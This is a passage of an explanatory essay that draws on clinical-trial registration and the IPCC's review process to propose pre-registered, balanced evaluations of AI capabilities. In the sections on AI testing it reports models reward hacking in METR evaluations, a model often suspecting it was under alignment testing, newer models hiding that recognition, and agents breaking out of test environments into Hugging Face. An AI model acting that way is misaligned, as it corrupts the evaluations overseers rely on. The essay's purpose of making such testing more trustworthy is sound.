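Congress followed with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which extended compulsory registration to most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage. It also required sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, whether or not a journal ever publishes them. Standard tables show how many patients completed each stage, the results for every registered outcome, and what side effects occurred. Lawyers and researchers disagreed for years about which trials the law covered,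 until detailed rules took effect in 2017. A sponsor that fails to report can face a fine of more than $10,000 a day, but the reporting rules impose no requirements on how a sponsor designs or runs a trial (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, 2026).

### Antidepressants in the FDA's files

Selective reporting is hard to measure because outsiders rarely know what a company left out. The FDA does, because it sees trial plans in advance and requires companies seeking approval to submit the results of all their later-stage trials. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, used the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants to trace what happened to 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

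| The FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published with the same conclusion | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Does not apply | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the published articles, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded, but by the FDA's count only 51% had. The drugs looked 32% more effective overall in the journals than in the complete data, and one drug looked 69% more effective. The drugs still beat the placebo in the FDA's data, so selective reporting exaggerated a real effect. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies and researchers had held back the failed trials or the journals had rejected them.

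Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA considered 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals reported all of these accurately. They also accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% of such trials for the older drugs. The published results overstated the newer drugs' effect by half as much as they had for the older drugs.

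Sponsors could still leave failed trials unpublished or depart from the planned analysis. The makers of vilazodone never published five unsuccessful trials. Two trials of desvenlafaxine each failed, and were published only in an article that pooled their results and did not use the planned method to account for patients who dropped out. The pooled result was statistically significant, but would not have been with the planned method.

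Registration probably helped, but Turner and colleagues concede that lawsuits and bad publicity might have changed the industry's reporting practices anyway. Registration also doesn't control how authors describe a result. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. Journals had published 15 of the trials as negative, but five of those had abstracts that concluded the treatment worked.

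### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) present striking evidence for registration in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later. Investigators had registered none of the earlier trials before publication and all of the later ones.

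The obvious explanation for the drop in positive results is that investigators could no longer pick the outcome that had worked. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials compared drugs with placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so the drop was not due to testing against stronger treatments. Industry funding would have made positive results more likely. But they also accept that ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves a new drug less to add, and that the institute had become much more involved in designing trials. Because every trial after 2000 was registered and none before it was, the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes at the same time.

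Their own list of trials raises a further difficulty, because 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, some as early as 1991. The investigators therefore registered them years after designing them. Registration before publication could have stopped investigators from switching outcomes at the end, but it cannot have shaped their original plans.

A comparison within the later trials is more convincing than the one between periods. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials could have claimed success, close to the 57% of the earlier period. We can't know whether they would have done so.

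### Switched outcomes and missing results

A registered plan does little good if nobody compares it with the published article. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change. The standard was broken in 58 of the 67 trial reports. Across all 67, authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them.

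Many of these faults were small, and Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether any of them would mislead a doctor. An honest researcher may have a good reason to change an outcome, and the standard allows it if the article reports the change. The journals' reaction was harder to excuse. The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected all of theirs, and the *New England Journal* told the team that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours, which may be why editors had not been doing it.

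Sponsors have also often neglected their duty to post results. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that, of 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019, 41% had posted them on time and 64% had posted them at all. Drug companies did better than universities and hospitals, and the US government did worst, with 31% of its trials reported on time.

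The FDA has rarely used its power to punish sponsors that fail to report trial results. By early 2022 it could have imposed more than $5 billion in fines, according to Turner and colleagues, and TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* noted in April 2026 that it had yet to collect any. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* counted eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials. Its analysis found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law probably covers, although the law firm King & Spalding noted that the agency had not said which years it had examined. Two more companies received formal notices in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026). Even a threat can work, as when the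 FDA gave Ocugen, a small biotechnology company, 30 days to submit the unreported results of an eye-drug trial that had missed its main goals, and the company met the deadline.

### The same freedom in AI scores

Nearly every drug sponsor hopes for a positive result, so readers know which direction of bias to allow for. In AI testing, the bias could go either way. A developer may want a high score to help sales and a low one for its safety report, while an evaluator who fears AI may find a high score too persuasive. Either could arrive honestly at the score they prefer, because the same model can produce very different scores.

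METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the first calculation gave about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning the model exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the estimate fell to about six hours once METR stopped counting those successes.

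In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Each method has some justification, because the model did not do the task but might have been able to if the shortcut had not been there. METR was right to publish all three figures and warn that they were not robust, but readers can still quote only the figure that suits their view of how fast AI is advancing.

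The software around a model, called a harness, matters as much as the scoring. It gives the model its tools, tracks what it has done and lets it retry failed steps. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. On 3 September 2026, the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models. OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the test.

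Letting a model use more tokens during a test also raises its score. When the UK AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens on simulated cyberattacks instead of 10 million, their performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. A tester who stops at 10 million tokens and one who continues to 100 million can therefore report different scores for the same model, even if both describe their methods truthfully.

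METR and the ARC Prize Foundation hid nothing in these cases, and METR keeps its tasks and scoring the same for the models it compares, which removes much of its freedom to choose. But nobody outside could know beforehand which number would count. OpenAI recommends that reports state what claim the test supports, the harness, the budget, the elicitation methods, and the checks for cheating and other distortions. This list is sensible, but testers can complete it after seeing the score, and it would be far more useful if they completed it before the test.

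### A biology trial with a primary outcome

Hong and colleagues (2026) pre-registered the primary outcome of their study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They tested whether AI would help people without laboratory experience do the kind of work needed to make a virus. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The investigators who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The primary outcome was the share of participants who completed the whole sequence of laboratory tasks.

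Only 5.2% of the AI group did so, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better on four of five individual tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded and 55% of the others did, a difference that just missed statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty included no effect.

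Without a registered primary outcome, Hong and colleagues could have led with the cell culture results, and a developer could have led with the failure to complete the sequence. Registration fixed which finding was the test and which were clues for the next study. It also limited what the developers could claim. Four people in the AI group and five in the other group finished the sequence. With five finishers in the other group, the AI group would have needed about 14 for the difference to be significant on a standard test. The trial gives good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but those models may still have helped, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger.

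### A registration for one evaluation

Most tests of dangerous capabilities could be registered as precisely as Hong's, even though they do not need 153 volunteers. The example below is for a test of whether a model, with its safeguards removed, can take over a company's computer network without human help. The numbers are illustrative, and experts in network defence would have to set real ones.

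| Item | What the evaluator records before the test |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights; its reasoning settings; which safeguards are off. If the developer changes the model before release, the result applies only to the old version |
| Tasks | Twenty private simulated networks that the model has never met. An outside engineer confirms beforehand that someone can break into each one |
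| Primary outcome | The number of networks, out of 20, that the model takes over in at least one of ten attempts |
| Elicitation budget | 100 million tokens per attempt; six weeks of staff time to improve the harness, using separate practice networks; then no further changes |
| Cheating | A run in which the model reads the answer or tampers with the scoring counts as a failure. The evaluator also reports the score with such runs counted as successes. If the model gets out of the test environment, the evaluator reports this separately as a finding about safety |
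| Thresholds | Five or more networks: capability present. Two to four: unclear. None or one: not found at this budget |
| Test recognition | How reviewers will look for signs that the model knew it was in a test, and how many such signs would make the result inconclusive |
| Reporting | Every outcome within 60 days of the last run, including those of an abandoned test, with a dated list of changes to the plan |

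The cheating rule has two parts because a model that breaks out of a test has failed the exercise but has also demonstrated the capability the exercise was meant to detect. OpenAI's agents did something like this when they broke into Hugging Face, and an evaluator who only scored those runs as failures would have understated the agents' capabilities.

The evaluator should also state in the registration what the test is too small to show. A model that can take over a quarter of all networks like these has only about a 2% chance of taking over one or none of the 20, so a score in that lowest band would be strong evidence against an ability of that size. A model that can take over a tenth of them would land in the lowest band about 39% of the time. Halving the uncertainty would require building many more networks, and the evaluator should say so before anyone calls the model safe.

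People on each side of the argument could then agree in writing how they would read each result. A sceptic and a pessimist, neither employed by the developer or the evaluator, might sign something like this:

| Result | What someone who thinks the risk is overstated accepts | What someone who thinks it is understated accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more networks | The model can attack networks of this kind without help; real defenders might still stop it | The test does not show that the model would attack anyone unprompted |
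| Two to four | The model has some ability, and a larger test is worth the money | The model has not crossed the threshold |
| None or one | A larger budget or a later version might do better | At this budget, this model is not a strong attacker, whatever other measures suggest |
| Inconclusive | This is no evidence that the model is safe | This is no evidence that the developer is hiding something |

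Either person could still change their mind after signing, but they would have to explain why a result they had accepted in advance no longer counted. This would be harder than finding a fault in a test whose result they already disliked. Some medical and scientific journals use a related model called Registered Reports, in which reviewers judge the question and methods before the study begins and the journal decides in principle whether to publish it. More than 300 journals had adopted or offered this model by late 2021, though leading medical journals have been slow to join.

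### When methods change every month

Drug trials run for years on a fixed product, whereas AI evaluators may get a new model a few days before its release and find a better harness the following week. A registration that took a month to write would be useless to them. But most of the text could stay the same from model to model, so an evaluator could prepare it before the model arrived. The example also allows new methods, since the evaluator may try anything on the practice networks during the six weeks and only has to leave the final 20 networks until afterward.

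If something has to change after that, the evaluator can amend the plan with a date and a reason, as drug sponsors often do. The date lets readers see whether the change came before or after the results. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit conclusion may mislead within days or weeks as AI systems change, and they want findings to come with explicit conditions for when they lapse. The registration is a good place for those conditions because it is written before the developer has a result it would like to keep citing.

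A stronger objection is that some of the best work cannot follow a plan. METR and Redwood learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face attack by noticing gaps in the records and asking for more. Brundage and colleagues want examiners to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge, and embedded evaluators will mostly work this way. They should not have to register each question in advance. Trials have long allowed exploration beside a primary outcome, as with Hong's cell-culture result, provided researchers label it. An evaluator could do the same by marking each finding as planned or unplanned. A planned test with a clean result would then carry more weight than a pattern noticed after reading a thousand transcripts, but readers could treat the pattern as a reason to run a planned test.

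### Sealed plans

Publishing a test plan can undermine the test. If the tasks or answers appear in the internet text that models train on, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Developers could also train a model to stay just under a known threshold. Similarly, the Gujarat auditors' readings clustered just below the pollution limit. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming.

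The evaluator could deposit the plan confidentially with a regulator or another trusted body and reveal it later. The FDA's files on drug trials already work partly like this.

Readers who don't trust any custodian could check the plan's date themselves with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and working backwards from a fingerprint to the file is practically impossible. Before the test, the evaluator adds a long random string to the plan, so that nobody can work out its contents by testing likely versions, and publishes only the fingerprint. After the test, it publishes the plan and the string, and anyone can rerun the calculation and check that the fingerprints match.

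The method has two loopholes. An evaluator could deposit ten plans with ten thresholds and later reveal only the one that suited the result, as a company might run several trials and publish one. To prevent this, the registry would have to number every deposit publicly, name the test it belongs to, and open all the deposits by a fixed date. An evaluator who had already tested an early version of the model could also write a plan to fit, because the fingerprint proves only when the plan existed, not what the evaluator knew at the time. The developer should therefore hand over the final version only after the deposit, and both should record when the handover took place.

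Opening the seal also makes the tasks unusable for later tests, and they may have taken months to build. The evaluator could deposit the plan and the tasks separately, then open the plan straight after the test and the tasks a year later, once it has replacements. Until then, a few outside experts, including at least one who doubts the danger, could read the tasks in confidence. If the tasks could help criminals, they might have to stay secret permanently, and readers would have to rely on those experts.

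### Models that recognise the test

A sealed plan stops a model from learning about one test in advance, but the model may still realise that it is being tested. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting that suggested high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of these runs Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control versions.

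When a model shows signs of knowing that it is being tested, a reader who trusts it could say that it had every reason to underperform and did not, while one who distrusts it could say that it behaved well because it knew. Pre-registration cannot settle which reading is right, but it can stop the evaluator from choosing one after seeing the scores. The evaluator might state in the plan that if reviewers find such signs in more than a fifth of runs, a low score will be reported as inconclusive. A high score on a dangerous task would still count, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks, except by cheating.

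The rule should be different for newer models, which Transluce found no longer mention in their written reasoning that they have recognised who is asking. An evaluator can therefore conclude very little when such a model shows no sign of recognition. The plan for these models would need a comparison that does not depend on what the model writes. For example, evaluators could give the model the same tasks in settings that look more and less like a test, and state beforehand how large a difference in scores would cast doubt on the result.

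### Who would insist on it

No journal editors require AI tests to be registered, but evaluators could register their tests voluntarily. AEF-1 could require a dated plan for any test whose result a developer or evaluator intends to cite as evidence that a model is dangerous or safe. Developers would probably not refuse a test because of a few pages of planning.

The duty to report would be harder to enforce, as it has been for drugs. A developer could still use a contract to block a result, or drop a planned check partway through, as Anthropic did during METR's assessment. If the registry listed every test at the start, anyone could see which reports were missing. DeVito and colleagues ranked drug sponsors by how many results they owed using only public data, and they keep the ranking up to date online. Someone could do the same for AI developers and evaluators without waiting for a regulator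 to collect a fine.

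## The IPCC's balanced authorship and agreed reports

A registered and fully reported test still covers only one narrow question about one model. Governments need to know what hundreds of such results show together, and experts with opposing views will give them conflicting summaries. In climate science, the IPCC summarizes the combined results for governments.

### From nomination to approval

Experts first draft an outline of each report. Governments approve it, settling the report's scope before anyone knows its findings. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the IPCC's elected Bureau picked 664 authors and review editors from 3,771 nominees (IPCC, 2025).

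Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), the Bureau should aim for author teams with a range of scientific views and expertise, a spread of regions, a mix of newcomers and experienced authors, and gender balance. Each team should have at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. Of the 664 people, 51% come from developing countries or economies in transition and 46% are women, up from 44% and 33% in the previous assessment.

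Carbon Brief's *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* found that half of the assessment's authors are citizens of countries in the global south but only 42% work there. The rules for selecting authors are also unclear. In March the IPCC (2026) told governments that it was uncertain whether the Bureau as a whole should choose them, or the part of it that runs each of the three working groups.

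Once the Bureau has appointed the authors, a report goes through five stages:

1. The authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed research. They must identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support" and give the arguments for them.
2. Outside experts comment on the draft, normally for eight weeks.
3. Governments and experts comment on a second draft for at least eight weeks.
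4. Review editors, normally two to four per chapter, check that the authors have dealt with the comments. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, they must also see that genuine controversies appear in the text.
5. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the full report without going through it in this way.

The IPCC then publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. The 2021 report on the physical science received 78,007 comments. A sceptic who thinks the authors dismissed a good objection can read their reply, which no reader can do for an audit or an AI evaluation.

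Governments have the most influence at the approval stage. *Politics of Approval*, a chapter in a scholarly book on the IPCC, describes it as the stage at which political struggle is most visible, because sentences from the summary are later used in ministers' speeches and climate negotiations. The summary must be consistent with the chapters, so delegates can remove true claims but can't add ones that the science does not support. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation in the 2014 report, wrote afterwards that delegates would accept his part of the summary only once the authors had cut almost 75% of it. The cuts did not affect the chapter itself.

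Line-by-line approval makes it harder for governments to disown a text they have agreed, according to its defenders, but it hasn't always stopped them from distancing themselves later. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the meeting "welcome" the report.

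### Words for uncertainty

The IPCC grades its findings on two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and combines the strength of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) with the agreement among experts (low, medium or high). Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and authors should use it only if they have enough evidence to quantify that probability.

Each likelihood word stands for a fixed range of probability, so readers can see how the science has changed from one report to the next.

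| Report | Wording on human influence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None given |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | At least 66% |
| 2007 | They "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | At least 90% |
| 2013 | Humans "extremely likely" caused more than half of the warming since 1951 | At least 95% |
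| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Stated as a fact |

Ordinary readers don't interpret the IPCC's probability words as the IPCC intends. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from the 2007 report and asked what probabilities the IPCC meant. The answers were much closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when the volunteers could consult a table of those definitions. Their answers were closer to the definitions when the number appeared next to the word in the sentence.

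The confidence scale would be particularly useful for AI because it distinguishes agreement based on little evidence from disagreement over plenty of evidence. The public tends to hear both described as "experts are uncertain".

### A false date for the glaciers

The IPCC's 2007 report on the impacts of climate change rated the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt so quickly. The date came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine interview. Reviewers had queried the passage, but it stayed in the published report.

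In November 2009 the Indian environment ministry published a paper by a glaciologist who doubted the IPCC's claim about how fast Himalayan glaciers were retreating. Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC withdrew the claim and expressed regret. Critics soon found other mistakes. The same volume put 55% of the Netherlands below sea level, but the correct figure was 26%, with another 29% at risk of river flooding. A Dutch government agency had supplied the wrong number.

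The date for the glaciers appeared in one sentence of a volume of nearly 1,000 pages, and it was not in the summary for policymakers. But every safeguard listed above had failed. In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. *Climate change assessments* (2010), which the council published that August, covered the IPCC's procedures but not its scientific conclusions.

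The council wanted review editors to use their authority when authors ignored comments. It also found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements that had little evidence or were too vague to disprove. PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) lists a management overhaul, more transparency and more room for alternative views among the recommendations. In 2011 the IPCC set up an executive committee to act between its full meetings, wrote a protocol for correcting errors, and revised its rules on review and on sources outside scientific journals.

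The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy until that year. Authors now fill in a disclosure form, and the IPCC reviewed the nomination of every author of the current assessment. The Bureau still finds the rules unclear, and this year it asked for a better definition of a conflict and for remedies other than exclusion.

The IPCC's conflict of interest policy distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. A person who holds a strong view but does not stand to gain from it has a bias. The remedy for bias is a team with different perspectives, rather than the person's exclusion. People who distrust AI evaluators often confuse the two. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer should withdraw from the assessment, but one who worries about AI can stay if the team also includes people who don't share that worry.

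### Too cautious or too closed

Some scientists complain that a document written by agreement will tend to understate the danger. *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that scientists value restraint and fear looking alarmist, so their forecasts lean towards the mild end. Its leading example is the IPCC's 2007 report, which projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any rapid change in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because the report's authors could not agree on how to estimate it. The report stated the omission, but people quoted the range without mentioning it.

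The record is more mixed than this suggests. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012) compared earlier IPCC projections with what had happened by 2011. Temperature had risen about as projected, but sea level was rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, compared with a best estimate of 2. The date for the glaciers, by contrast, was an exaggeration. Caution seems to do most harm when experts can't agree on how to model a severe outcome and therefore say little about it.

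In 2021 the IPCC handled the ice sheets differently. It gave a likely range for sea level rise by 2100 of up to about one metre, and added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres "cannot be ruled out" under very high emissions. That seems the better way to report a severe outcome that some experts fear and others find implausible.

Others complain that consensus shuts out dissent. Richard Tol, an economist who co-led a chapter on economic effects, withdrew from the team writing the summary of the 2014 impacts report. He said early drafts had treated climate change as a manageable problem, but later ones were all about "the four horsemen of the apocalypse".

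The IPCC's defenders could point out that Tol's view survived in the summary, although he had left the team writing it. The approved text stated that for most economic sectors climate change would matter less than changes in population, income and technology. Tol also remained an author of his chapter. His own work contained mistakes too, and in 2014 he published a correction to his influential 2009 article on the costs of warming.

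Even so, the IPCC gave Tol no good way to disagree in public except to leave. An author who thinks a summary has the wrong emphasis can't attach a signed note to it. Readers would have learned more from one page by Tol on what he would have written, with a reply from his colleagues, than from newspaper interviews about his departure.

### Whether agreement persuades opponents

The IPCC's findings contributed to the Paris agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and governments use its reports to plan, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). International courts have also cited the reports.

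The IPCC has done much less to convince the people most inclined to disbelieve it. McCright and Dunlap (2011) analysed ten years of Gallup polls in the United States. In 2001, 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans believed that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010 the figures were 70% and 29%, although the IPCC had published two major assessments in between and become steadily more certain. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, 70% of liberal Democrats and 15% of conservative Republicans trusted climate scientists a lot to give full and accurate information on the causes of climate change. These surveys can't show what would have happened without the IPCC, and American politicians had much more to do with the split than any report did, but the agreed reports clearly did not prevent it.

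*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people, some of whom read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Those who read the message estimated scientists' agreement more accurately, an effect of 0.47 standard deviations. Their own belief in climate change rose by only 0.06 to 0.10, depending on the measure, and the message had no direct effect on their support for public action. A second version, which added that most scientists also call climate change a crisis, was no more effective.

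The message had more effect on people who leaned to the right or trusted climate scientists less, partly because more of them had already underestimated the agreement. It didn't provoke a backlash. The participants were online volunteers who read one message once, so a campaign over years might have a larger or smaller effect. On this evidence, telling people that experts agree corrects their beliefs about what experts think, but only slightly changes their own views on the subject.

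Checking the data in person can be more persuasive. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist, thought that critics had raised fair doubts about the world's temperature records. He assembled a team to rebuild them, partly funded by a foundation of the oil industrialist Charles Koch. In 2012 he called himself a "converted skeptic" and attributed nearly all of the warming to humans. Anthony Watts, who ran a popular sceptical website, had promised in March 2011 to accept whatever Muller's team found. When the first results confirmed the warming that October, Watts rejected them and objected to the methods. Muller's conversion impressed some people who would never have read an IPCC report, but few of those who had made a public career of doubt followed him.

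### The price of government approval

IPCC decisions need every government's agreement, so any one government can block them. Since early 2024, governments have failed at six meetings in a row to agree on when the IPCC's next three main reports will appear. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs one of the working groups, told Reuters that this decision usually takes "a matter of minutes".

The scientists in charge have proposed finishing all three reports by September 2028, before governments meet that November to review progress under the Paris agreement. India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China want more time. They argue that authors in poorer countries, who do this work unpaid alongside their normal jobs, cannot keep up with a rushed schedule. Supporters of the earlier date suspect the oil producers among those countries of stalling. Both the concern about workload and the suspicion of stalling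 may be justified. The United States, the IPCC's largest funder, left the organisation in January 2026.

The October meeting in Addis Ababa also ended without a budget for 2027. Governments agreed on one online in the first week of December and postponed talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported. Vautard called the IPCC's announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", and said that work could continue only under very difficult conditions.

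A climate report is still mostly accurate if it comes out a year late, but an AI report delayed that long would describe models that are no longer in use.

### Two panels for AI

Two AI bodies resemble the IPCC, but neither gives governments a veto over the text. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, published a preliminary first report on 1 July 2026.

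| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Governments and observer organisations | About 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN name an advisory panel | Candidates answered an open call; the Secretary-General proposed 40 and the General Assembly appointed them |
| Who writes | Hundreds of unpaid authors in chapter teams | The chair and a writing team, with advice from about 100 experts | The 40 members, from 37 countries |
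| How dissent appears | In the text, if it has significant support; reviewers' comments and the replies are public | In the text, usually without names; comments stay private | The first report included only findings with broad agreement |
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, the summary, line by line | No, though they can comment on drafts | No |
| Timetable | Every five to seven years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs on urgent topics |

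The International AI Safety Report is most open about disagreement when it discusses loss of control, a future in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems. The 2025 edition says that some experts consider this implausible, some think it likely, and others give it a modest probability but take it seriously because it would be so severe. But readers can't tell how many experts hold each view or who they are, and the reviewers' comments that might show this are not public.

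The International AI Safety Report can respond to new developments faster than the IPCC. OpenAI announced striking results from a new model after the 2025 edition was finished, so the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note about them. Two short updates followed in the autumn, because a year had proved too long to wait. However, governments do not approve the report, so none has committed itself to what it says. Time magazine reported that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second.

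The UN panel started with the same handicap, because the United States voted against its appointment in the General Assembly. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa said the panel deliberately required broad scientific agreement before including a finding. Brysse and colleagues would expect such a rule to produce understatement, but the report was not mild. Its central warning, on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Still, the rule leaves little chance for a minority view, whether more relaxed or more alarmed, to be included. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

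### Balance of region and balance of opinion

The UN panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, which makes it hard for any region to dismiss the report as the work of others. The panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, and that companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading models. A panel spread evenly across the world will therefore include few people who have worked on such a model. Even so, the broad membership may be justified, because countries that only use AI have a large stake in what it does. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) notes that many of them cannot inspect or audit the systems they depend on.

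Regional balance does not bring balance between people who fear AI and people who think the fear is overdone. The IPCC asks its Bureau to reflect the range of scientific views, but it has never tried to seat equal numbers of believers and doubters. It considers whether a view has significant scientific support. It has sometimes chosen well-known doubters, such as the American climate sceptics Richard Lindzen and John Christy, who were lead authors of chapters in the 2001 report.

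Choosing a team for its opinions can damage the credibility of its work. In 2025 the US Department of Energy asked five critics of mainstream climate science, including Christy, to write their own assessment. They worked in private. Their report persuaded hardly anyone who did not already agree with it, and more than 85 scientists answered with a rebuttal of over 400 pages. In January 2026 a federal judge found that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a fair balance of viewpoints.

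The IPCC can rely on published research for balance because the literature on climate science is large. Research on catastrophic risk from AI is young, and much of it argues about systems that do not yet exist, so anyone deciding which views have "significant support" is judging the dispute itself. A panel on AI therefore needs a deliberate mix of opinions more than the IPCC does.

The scientists' letter of October 2026 shows how an unbalanced list of signatories looks to outsiders. About 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set standards for containment (the measures that keep a model inside its test environment) and to keep a register of serious failures, which would eventually become public. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, quotes David Lie, a Toronto professor who signed, as saying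 that the group had consulted people in both AI and computer security. But Bengio and Hinton have signed many earlier warnings, so their signatures give a doubter little new evidence.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not sign. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) includes no statement from him about the letter, but reports his argument that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that in a lecture in Paris in September he called language models very limited and accused people who predict catastrophe of "an enormous superiority complex".

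His explanation of the incidents is consistent with what the letter asks for. If agents broke out of their tests because engineers had secured the tests badly, standards for securing tests and a register of failures are the natural remedy. Some of LeCun's allies might have supported the letter if a few of them had helped draft it. The drafters could have left out any claim about where AI is heading and still asked for the same body.

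### Opponents who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, usually with a neutral colleague to settle disputes, and publish the result under all their names. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method and used it to re-examine his own 2010 finding that people's day-to-day happiness stops rising once they earn about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth had found in 2021 that it keeps rising. With Barbara Mellers as the neutral party, the two reanalysed Killingsworth's data and reported in 2023 that each had been partly right. Happiness levelled off at about $100,000 for the unhappiest fifth of people and kept rising for the rest.

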